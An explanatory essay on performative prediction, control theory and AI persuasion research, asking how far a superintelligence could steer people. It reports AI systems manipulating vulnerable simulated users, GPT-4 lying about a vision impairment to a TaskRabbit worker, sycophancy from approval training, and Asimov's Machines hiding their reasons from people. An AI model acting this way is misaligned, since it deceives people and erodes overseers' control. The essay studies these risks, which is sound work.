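In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a person for whom no such forecast exists, because he wants above all to prove the forecaster wrong. If he is told he will turn left, he turns right. Giving a probability doesn't help either. If he turns left whenever the announced chance of that is below 50 percent, and right otherwise, his actual chance of turning left jumps from 100 percent to 0 and never equals the forecast. The theorem doesn't apply because his response isn't continuous.

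A crowd of people who try to defy forecasts can be easier to forecast than one of them. Suppose a thousand such people have different thresholds, so that 70 percent turn left if the forecast is that 30 percent will, 60 percent turn left if the forecast is 40 percent, and so on. A forecast that half will turn left is then correct, even though every one of them is trying to defy it.

Forecasters can also keep their predictions secret. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events. A forecaster who sealed the prediction in an envelope could be right about Scriven's contrarian every time. Scriven answered that the contrarian might have the same data and methods as the forecaster, and so work out the prediction himself. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven was assuming both could finish their calculations. Each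 has to work out what the other will do, so the more one calculates, the more the other must calculate too. A superintelligence would have far more computing power than the person it was predicting, so it could finish its calculations when the person could not.

### One bank and three correct forecasts

A public forecast can also have several correct values. Suppose that an authority publishes the chance *p* of a run on a bank, and that a run then follows with probability

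*R*(*p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*)

This curve is invented, but its shape is plausible because depositors ignore a very small risk, panic at a large one and are most sensitive to changes in between. A published forecast *p* is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*, which rearranges to *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 would each be correct once published.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance that follows | Average squared error |
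|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 16% | 0.14 |
| 40% | 35% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 65% | 0.23 |
| 75% | 84% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The middle forecast, 50 percent, is unstable. Suppose the authority observes many similar banks and each time publishes, as its new forecast, the frequency of runs that followed its last one. If it starts at 45 percent, its later forecasts are 43, 39, 34, 26, 17, 8, 2 and then almost 0. If it starts at 55 percent, they rise through 57, 61, 66, 74, 83, 92 and 98 towards 100. This happens because the slope of the curve, 6*p*(1 − *p*), is 1.5 at 1/2, so each round multiplies a small error by about 1.5. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small errors shrink towards zero and both forecasts are stable.

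A forecaster can get a perfect score by publishing 0, in which case the bank survives, or 1, in which case it fails, so a forecaster graded only on accuracy has no reason to prefer either future. If it cared even slightly about something else, such as the value of its own investments, it could choose the future it preferred without losing accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares's point that good predictors with the same information converge holds only if their predictions don't affect the outcome. Here, two flawless forecasters with identical information could choose opposite forecasts, and whichever one was published would come true.

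Scoring a forecaster on accuracy may even reward it for causing the worse outcome. Suppose the correct forecast were a 10 percent chance of a bank run if people stayed calm and a 99 percent chance if they panicked. The average squared error would be 0.09 for the 10 percent forecast and about 0.01 for the 99 percent forecast, so the forecaster would score better by setting off the panic.

### Models that change their own data

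Most machine learning assumes that the data come from a source that the model cannot affect. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption and called the resulting problem performative prediction. They let the distribution of the data depend on which model is in use. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution that appears after someone starts using that model. The performative risk is the model's average error on that distribution:

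PR(*θ*) = average of loss(*z*; *θ*), with the data *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The parameters *θ* appear both in the forecasts and in the world that the forecasts help to create, so a model can be best in two senses. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that appear while the first is in use. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, meaning that it does best when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

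*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people its model rates as likely to default. The extra cost makes them more likely to default. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true chance of default in one group of borrowers is 20 percent plus half the chance the model gives. If the model gives 40 percent, 40 percent default, so the forecast is stable. Its average squared error is 0.24.

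If the model gives these borrowers a zero chance of default, they get cheap loans, and 20 percent default. The forecast is false, but its average squared error is only 0.20, the lowest any forecast can achieve here. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast gets the best expected score, but this guarantee holds only when the forecast doesn't affect the event.

The error has the same two parts as in the eviction example:

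average squared error = (*p* − *R*(*p*))² + *R*(*p*)(1 − *R*(*p*))

A cleverer forecaster can still reduce the first part, its own mistake. A forecaster that affects people can also reduce the second part, the uncertainty in the outcome, by making their behaviour easier to predict. In the loan example, the false forecast adds 0.04 to the first part and subtracts 0.08 from the second.

This false forecast happens to help the borrowers, but a small change to the assumptions would make a false forecast hurt them. If the true chance of default is 30 percent plus half the forecast, the model gets its lowest error by forecasting that every borrower is certain to default. The bank then charges them the highest rates and 80 percent default, whereas an honest forecast of 60 percent would have led to 60 percent defaulting. The false forecast has a lower error than the honest one because it causes more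 people to default.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the error learning, which means fitting the data as they are now, and steering, which means moving the data to where the error is lower. In the original loan example, suppose the bank now forecasts 40 percent and tests the zero forecast on its existing records. The error on those records rises from 0.24 to 0.40, so a bank that could only learn would reject the zero forecast. If the bank adopts it anyway, people's behaviour changes and the error falls to 0.20.

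### Retraining until the data settle

In practice, organisations deal with changing data by retraining their models on fresh records. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves as the model's parameters change, and *β* measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. If the model makes a single forecast and the loss is squared error, *γ*/*β* is 1, so the condition means that the outcome must move by less than the forecast does.

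In the loan example the outcome moves half as far as the forecast, so retraining works. Starting from zero, the bank's forecasts go to 20, 30, 35 and 37.5 percent, and approach 40. In the bank-run example the outcome can move 1.5 times as far, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and there are three stable forecasts instead of one. (In this technical sense even the fragile forecast of 1/2 is stable, because it is the best forecast for the data that it produces.)

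When forecasts are self-defeating, retraining can make them swing back and forth. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a navigation app predicts a long delay there, so that the actual delay in minutes is 50 minus 1.5 times the app's last prediction. A prediction of 20 minutes would be correct. But an app that starts at 22 and updates to match each new delay would predict 17, then 24.5, then about 13, missing by more each time. Retraining never reaches the correct forecast, even though one exists, as Simon's argument implies.

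Even when retraining converges to a stable model, that model may not be optimal. The bank in the loan example settles on 40 percent and cannot tell from its records that zero would score better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. To find the optimal model, the bank would have to try different models on people or know in advance how they would respond.

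Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study a case in which that knowledge can be learned. They assume that a forecast affects a person's outcome but not the personal details used to make the forecast. They prove that a single predictor of how people respond to each possible forecast can supply near-optimal decisions for many goals, even conflicting ones. The same predictor could help a school get more pupils to graduate or help someone make more of them drop out. Their method trains the predictor on data in which forecasts or decisions were assigned to people at random, which in practice means running an experiment on them.

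### Measuring a platform's power

The strength of these effects depends partly on who makes the forecast. A navigation app with millions of users can redirect traffic, while an app with ten users can't. In 2022 Hardt and colleagues turned this into a measure called performative power. It is the average change in users' behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm:

*P* = the largest value, over all changes *f* open to the platform, of the average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z_f*(*u*)

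Here *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now and *z_f*(*u*) is what that user would do after change *f*. The investigator chooses which behaviour to look at and how to measure distance. In a simple economic model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most performative power, that personalised predictions increase it, and that it falls to zero if two platforms' services are perfect substitutes.

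Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in online search. They built a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before users saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. Over five months it recorded clicks from about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42 percent, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. The drop reached 66 percent when advertisements or shopping boxes also appeared above the results. The effects on Bing were larger, but less certain because participants seldom used it.

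In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the experiment to estimate Google's power over a rival site. They suppose that 80 percent of the rival's search visitors come from Google, and 70 percent of those come while the site is among the top two results. With a slightly reduced effect of 0.8 × 0.66, Google could divert 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 percent, of the rival's search visitors.

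Performative power measures how much a platform can change people's behavior, but not whether it can make them do a particular thing when they resist, which control requires. The participants in the experiment had no reason to resist, since they were looking for a web page and clicked on results near the top. A person who badly wanted one particular shop would probably scroll down to find it.

### Changing people while learning about them

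Each time a forecast changes people's behaviour, the data the forecaster has collected become a worse guide to everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how badly a model can do when it learns from a sample of people who react to its forecasts. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted and the wider population does the opposite, so the model does very well in testing but fails in general use.

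Normally a larger sample gives a more reliable model. But if *m* of the *n* people sampled change their behaviour in response to the model's predictions, the guaranteed limit on its extra error includes a term that grows with *m*/*n*. Enlarging the sample doesn't remove that term unless the fraction who react also shrinks towards zero. Retraining on the same people can make the term grow further, in some cases exponentially with the number of rounds.

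Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records. Job centres predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and offer those people training, which helps some of them find work. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3 percent) had records that changed within two weeks. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model's forecasts. With 95 percent confidence, the model's error on the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. For comparison, always answering 50 percent gives a total error of 0.69. Of the 0.3, 0.01 came from the limited size of the sample and 0.29 from the 3 percent whose records had changed.

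The figure of 0.3 is an upper bound, and the actual error might be far smaller. The bound is so high because the proofs assume almost nothing about how people react. Rodemann and colleagues show that a forecaster can tighten the bound by recording how many people react in each round. A system with a good model of people's reactions could do better still. So this trade-off would limit a superintelligence only while it didn't know how people would respond, although it might have to provoke some responses to find out.

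### When training rewards predictable people

In the loan example, the bank could get a better score by changing its borrowers. Whether a machine would learn to do this by itself depends on how its developers train it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this early on in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They point out that a system rewarded for predicting users' clicks can improve either by getting better at predicting or by making its users easier to predict.

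In one simple test, a program has to predict two random numbers that vary around zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. The program can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did this, because their training counted only the current error.

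Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had made their own future easier got better scores and survived. Large populations often learned to do this, though the reward had not changed. Selection among the copies could produce this behavior without any program having a concept of influence.

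The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing a simulated user an article increased that user's interest in its topic and affected whether similar users came back. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones and changed users' interests more. They also changed their users more when compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, as long as that accuracy was above about 60 percent. The simulation was designed so that recommendations always changed users to some degree. Its results show that a different training method can increase that change, but they don't measure how much real news feeds change people.

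Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another program benefited from any change it had made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues argued that recommenders trained for long-term engagement have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. They showed in simulations that developers can estimate these shifts before release and train a recommender to avoid them. The conditions that produce the incentive have become more common. In 2020 the programs needed an extra layer of selection to behave as if they looked ahead, but developers now routinely reward AI agents for the outcome of a long task.

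A forecasting system has an incentive to steer events toward its forecasts when people read those forecasts before the event and developers then use the results for further training. If developers instead train it only on questions that were settled before training began, its answers can't affect the outcomes, so it can improve its score only by learning. One proposed safeguard is to grade an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, solely on answers that nobody has read.

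### Prediction as a means of power

In *Prophecy* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that prediction is mainly a means of power. On this view, a forecast about people often works more like an instruction than a report. Someone with authority announces what will happen, other people adjust to it, and the result is then mistaken for foresight.

Many of the cases above support her. The bank's forecast of default sets the interest rate that helps cause the default, and the doctor's forecast of death can end the treatment. Biggs's explanation of how false beliefs survive also supports her. When one person has power over another, he writes, the weaker person can't effectively challenge the belief, so it can last long enough to come true. His extreme example is a prisoner whose captors torture him until he confesses to being a terrorist. Morgenstern had already noted that the effect of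 an economic forecast depends on the forecaster's authority and reach.

But many forecasts don't change what they forecast. A weather forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas, but not whether it rains. When forecasters on Metaculus estimate how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, their estimates almost certainly don't affect the number. Such forecasts are useful because they are accurate, and they give some power to the people who read them. A farmer who knows that frost is coming can cover the crops, and the forecaster gains nothing at the farmer's expense.

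Other forecasts do change the outcome, but in a way the people concerned would welcome. Some American school districts use a model to identify pupils who may not graduate, so that teachers can help them. If the help works, the warnings turn out to be wrong. The school is using power over its pupils, but it needs to know which of them are at risk to use that power well, so the accuracy of the warnings matters. It would hardly matter if prediction were mainly a disguise for power.

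Véliz's thesis is too broad as a claim about all prediction, but it works much better as a claim about forecasts by institutions that also decide what happens to the people they assess. Two questions help identify these cases: whether a different forecast would have changed the outcome, and whether the person could have seen the forecast and disputed it. When a lender rejects an applicant because of a secret score, a different score would have changed the decision, and the applicant could not have seen or disputed the score.

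A superintelligence could use its predictions to steer events without publishing them. Even a private prediction can change events if its holder acts on it. A system that knew how each person would respond to each of its possible actions could keep that knowledge to itself and choose accordingly.

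## Ways of steering people without force

Much steering needs far less knowledge than that. The thermostat described earlier needs no forecast, because it responds to the difference between the actual and target temperatures, whatever caused it. Engineers call this feedback control, and it works on people too. A shop can cut the price of its winter coats every week until they sell, without knowing what its customers are thinking.

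The drawback of correcting errors is that the controller reacts only after something has gone wrong. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates this with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only once the blood has cooled. When icy air blows past the cow, however, nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces heat before the blood cools, so the brain's temperature rises without falling first. Correcting errors always leaves some error, whereas a controller that detects the cause of an error can in principle leave none. Prediction therefore improves control, but a controller can do without it if some mistakes are acceptable.

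### How many responses a controller needs

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby also worked out how many different responses a controller needs. His law of requisite variety is often put as a demand for as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a more careful version:

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

Here *V* is variety, which can be counted in bits, *D* stands for the disturbances, *R* for the controller's responses and *E* for the outcomes that remain. *K* is buffering, the variety that disappears without any response. Suppose a call centre receives 64 kinds of complaint (6 bits) and its clerks have 8 scripted answers (3 bits). If the same answer to two different complaints always leads to two different results, there will be at least 8 kinds of result (3 bits). If some complaints would sort themselves out anyway, the clerks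 need fewer answers. Bacteria find food and avoid poisons with just two actions, making random movements either more often or less often.

A language model can write a new reply to each objection, while a leaflet gives every reader the same text. The model therefore rarely runs out of replies, though it may be able to respond only with words.

A controller may also need to know which response to use. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd prove that if a controller reduces uncertainty by observing the system, it must gather at least as much information as the difference between that reduction and the largest reduction possible without observing.

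Suppose someone in a dark room can flip the ten light switches from earlier but can't tell which way they point. If all 1,024 settings were equally likely beforehand, they are still equally likely after any amount of flipping. To turn everything off, this person has to learn the position of every switch, which takes 10 bits. But if the room has a master switch that turns everything off, the person can press it without learning any of the positions.

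Some ways of steering people resemble the master switch. A town can change where every passenger waits by moving its only bus stop, without knowing anything about them. To persuade each passenger through conversation, a system has to find out what each one cares about.

### Whether a good controller must contain a model

Conant and Ashby claimed that any good controller must be a model of whatever it controls. Their theorem assumes that the probabilities of events in the controlled system are fixed or change slowly. They define successful control as making outcomes vary as little as possible, even if the outcomes are always bad. Under these conditions, the simplest of the best controllers always responds to a given event in the system with the same action. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to actions a model.

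The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A controller that is not a model can do equally well, provided it is more complicated than necessary. The mapping may also assign the same action to every event, and then the "model" contains no information about the system.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the result by changing what counts as a model. They prove that if a system can keep itself or its surroundings within some range, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs that it updates as signals arrive. The theorem covers even thermostats. The beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the system, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a system knows much about what it regulates.

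*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) has more bearing on capable AI. It shows that anyone who can give an agent enough different goals and watch what it does can work out a world model from its choices. A world model here is a set of approximate probabilities for what happens next after each action in each situation.

Suppose a robot works in a room where pulling a lever sometimes turns on a light. An investigator gives it a goal that it can meet either by pressing a red button and then having the light come on at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or by pressing a blue button and having the light come on more than 30 times. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance. If it presses blue when the threshold is 30 and red when the threshold is 40, the light probably comes on in 30 to 40 percent of pulls. By repeating this for every action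 and situation, the investigator can recover the whole model of the room.

If *P* is a true probability and *P̂* the recovered one, the error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

where *n* is the number of successive subgoals the agent can handle and *δ* is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For an event with a 50 percent chance and an agent with a failure rate of 10 percent, the bound is about 11 percentage points at 51 subgoals and about 1 point at 5,001. Long plans therefore require accurate knowledge. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities, as Richens and colleagues also prove.

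The proof assumes an agent that sees everything and never acts at random, in a world with finitely many states where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and sometimes act at random, although an investigator recovers a less accurate model from random behaviour. The other assumptions still don't fit human affairs. A country can't return to the day before an election, and people who have been fooled once may respond differently next time.

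The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model when it acts. But it gives a reason to expect that a machine able to carry out many long plans involving people would have learned a good deal about how people respond. Anything it couldn't learn in advance it would have to learn by acting and watching, and Richens and colleagues point out that the speed of the surroundings limits such learning. For example, even a machine that thought a million times faster than a town council would have to wait for the council to vote before it could learn from the result.

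### Small pushes in a chaotic system

Feedback also avoids much of the difficulty that chaos causes for forecasters. If any deviation from a system's intended path doubles every round, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten rounds when nobody intervenes, so a forecaster needs ever more precise instruments to see further ahead. Suppose instead that a controller measures the deviation each round to within 0.001 and pushes back by twice the measured amount. The remaining deviation is then twice the measuring error, so it never exceeds 0.002 however long the process runs, even if the instruments never improve.

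In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into a practical method. A chaotic system repeatedly comes close to repeating paths, follows one for a while and then leaves it. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that the controller picks one of these paths and makes small, well-timed adjustments to keep the system on it. The controller has to wait until the system comes close to that path by itself. In the doubling example, a controller whose largest push is 0.01 can correct only deviations smaller than 0.01.

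Small pushes of this kind determine which of its existing behaviors a system follows. They work better on a chaotic system, because one that has settled into a stable cycle barely responds to them.

A controller that relies on feedback also has to keep watching, because noise can occasionally throw the controlled system far from its path, as *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* notes. Some methods work without observation. For example, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how fast vibration forces a double pendulum to stand upright. But *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point*, a 2015 paper on keeping a spacecraft in orbit, warns that an operator using such methods can't choose which regular motion the system ends up in.

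Heninger and Johnson argue that if some human behaviour is impossible to predict, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. One reader replied that an expert pinball player doesn't forecast the ball's path, but keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. The reply is right about a system that stays in contact with the person. It doesn't apply to the kind of plan that AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) questions, in which an AI makes a single remark that changes somebody's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events, because the AI can't correct anything after that remark.

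A harder problem for the machine, raised by another reader of Heninger and Johnson, is that other people steer events too. If they observe and react more often than the machine does, they can cancel its influence with much less intelligence. Suppose a company spreads a rumour about a rival once a week, and the rival answers customers' questions every morning. The rival can counter each rumour without predicting it, provided it notices the rumour in time and can reach the same customers. Opponents can also make themselves harder to predict by basing some decisions on a coin toss. A machine avoids most of this problem if it reacts faster than its opponents or can cut them off from the people it is steering.

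### Persuasion

In conversation, each reply shows the persuader how the last argument was received. Conversation is also where researchers have most thoroughly compared AI with skilled people at steering others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

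The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control chats, and how many points further the AI moved it.

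| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI for about eight hours and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

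When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The debaters had averaged 54 words a reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which partners had told them more falsehoods.

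The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more, not through deep insight into each person. That makes the result less mysterious but hardly reassuring, since an AI can easily produce a lot of text.

The fourth experiment involved real money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control chats, while the AI raised 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' increase. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, but they normally work face to face, and nobody knows whether the AI would still raise more outside text.

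### Who moves, and for how long

Most of the change in opinion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, people made a decision about a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they chose.

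An effect of 1.9 points after one short chat is still remarkable, and it could matter in a close political contest. But if only one adult in twenty had such a chat, the average opinion in the whole population would be only about a tenth of a point different some months later. The participants were also paid to stay and talk, whereas a campaign would have to find people willing to do that for nothing, and would probably have to talk to them more than once. It is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

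Averages also hide how differently people respond. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from a language model. Of the 84 people whose opinion changes they sorted into groups, 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the model's side on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer, after a large early shift that partly reversed. The sample is small, but it suggests that an average can be moderate even when about half the people hardly respond.

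In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0 for people who knew less. It was smaller still among people who already agreed, partly because they had less room to move. Of those who began against the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. All these people had agreed to take part, so the results don't cover people who refuse to have the conversation.

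### Arranging the choices

A system can also steer people without changing their opinions, by changing what they choose between or when each option is rewarded. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan gave an early demonstration in 2020. People repeatedly chose between two options on a screen, and some choices earned a reward. A program timed the rewards to steer people toward one particular option, but it had to assign the same number of rewards to each.

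The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate how people play such games. They then trained the program against this imitation before testing it on real players, who chose the target option about 70 percent of the time. The program made the other option's rewards available when the player was unlikely to choose it. This satisfied the rule requiring equal rewards for both options, but players missed many of the other option's rewards. Steering players this way depended on predicting which option they were about to choose.

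Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein turned a similar task into an academic competition in "choice engineering". Some entrants designed their reward schedules with mathematical models of how people learn, and others relied on general psychological principles. A schedule based on a mathematical model won, according to the results Dan, Ori Plonsky and Loewenstein published in 2025. So a quantitative model of people can be useful even when it predicts individual choices only roughly.

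In these games both options were worth the same, so the players had no reason to prefer either. Outside the laboratory, people usually care which option they get, and effects tend to be smaller. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published academic trials of "nudges", such as reworded letters and simpler forms, with the complete records of two large American nudge units. The academic trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average and the nudge units' trials by 1.4. Much of the difference arose because successful trials are more likely to be published. The units' figure is the better guide to what an ordinary nudge achieves, although nobody in those trials adjusted the nudge to each person as Dezfouli's program did.

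### Influence learned from approval

An AI can learn to persuade people without anyone intending it to. Developers often train language models on users' ratings, and a model can get a good rating by helping someone or by telling them what they want to hear.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on the approval of simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate them. In one conversation, a model told a simulated recovering addict that he needed a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily miss it. Further safety training sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

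Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, but there is also evidence from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported the same year, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering model's answers more highly, so training on their ratings would encourage more flattery.

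In such cases the system steers towards approval, and it changes what people believe or do either as a means to that approval or as a side effect. Nobody chose the direction of those changes. Learned influence therefore shows how steering can arise without anyone asking for it, though it is a poor example of a machine with a plan for humanity.

### Money, jobs and institutions

A wage gives people a new reason to cooperate every month, whereas persuasion wears off. Money also reduces the need to know people well. An employer who needs ten drivers can advertise a good wage without predicting who will apply.

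Direct evidence that AI systems can steer people this way is thin. In a 2023 test before its release, GPT-4 got a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, after telling the worker that it had a vision impairment. Researchers had set up the task and helped the model carry it out. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because the staff talked the model into giving them discounts.

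Software with a narrower job has done better. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, including places with two competing stations. When both stations appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose and drivers paid more, without anyone having persuaded them to. Margins did not rise when only one station appeared to have adopted an algorithm.

Institutions can have long-lasting effects because a rule stays in force until someone changes it. But even a rule that works immediately can lose most of its effect as people make other decisions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that when an American company enrolled new staff in its pension plan automatically and let them opt out, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of similar staff who had to sign up. James Choi and colleagues found in 2024, however, that automatic enrolment raises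 saving by only about 0.6 percent of income in the long run, because people change jobs and withdraw the money.

A comment on *you can't predict a game of pinball* suggests changing tax and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people build houses on exposed coasts. This would reduce hurricane damage without requiring a forecast of any particular storm. It would need somebody with authority over taxes and insurance, and it would take many years, during which other people could notice and reverse the change. There seems to be no experiment in which an AI had that kind of authority.

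A nearer-term way to steer people is to control the AI systems that do the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute rely on the same few AI systems, the companies that build them can sway the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### What a stronger system could add

A superintelligence may not improve on the AI by as much as the AI improved on the debaters. The AI led because it made more claims, and greater intelligence can't make the other person read faster. In a typical conversation, the AI wrote six replies of 294 words, or about 1,760 words in 14 minutes. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so even someone who did nothing but read could take in only about twice as much. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, had added about 4 points. If the same pattern continued, doubling the number from there would add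 two or three more.

A superintelligence might find arguments that persuade more per word, or earn a person's trust over years. The experiments don't show how much this would achieve, because they used single conversations between strangers. A listener's friend or family doctor may be much harder to out-argue than a debating champion the listener has never met. Rivals could also use AI, and none of the experiments let an opposing side respond.

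Better prediction might help a persuader most in choosing whom to approach. In Moore and colleagues' data, the average shift across both groups was about 23 points. A persuader who could have picked out the responsive people beforehand, and spoken only to them, would have averaged 44 without better arguments. The researchers identified those people only afterwards, from how their opinions had moved. The responsive group had also tended to receive more emotional messages. Nobody has yet shown that a system can recognise such people before the conversation starts.

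## Stories of a superintelligence that steers human lives

Nobody can run an experiment on a machine that doesn't exist yet, so people who argue about much stronger AI systems often argue from stories. Five of these stories imagine very different machines, and each story's assumptions are often easier to miss than its plot.

### Machines that allow for disobedience

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four huge computers called the Machines, one for each region of the planet, run the world economy. Engineers built them in ten steps, using each calculating brain to help design a more complicated one, and people can no longer check the result. Fifteen years later, I. J. Good described a similar process, which he called an intelligence explosion. Managers follow the Machines' instructions because doing so works. Asimov's robots may not harm a person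 or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. The Machines apply this rule to humanity as a whole.

Then a steel company makes too much steel, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a mercury mine's output drops. Stephen Byerley, who co-ordinates the world government, discovers that men involved in these small failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He decides that they are trying to discredit the Machines by disobeying instructions, and he plans to ban the Society.

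The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that disobeying the Machines can't work, because they treat disobedience as data. If a manager always makes 10 percent less steel than he is told to, a Machine that wants 900 tonnes will tell him to make 1,000. She concludes that the errors are deliberate and that the Machines are moving their opponents out of important jobs. One man loses his factory after the Machine lets a more efficient competitor open in the same city and doesn't warn him. Another resigns after a Machine finds a mistake in his calculations. Nobody is badly hurt. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine about the steel, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks it is withholding the explanation because people would be unhappy to learn that they had lost control.

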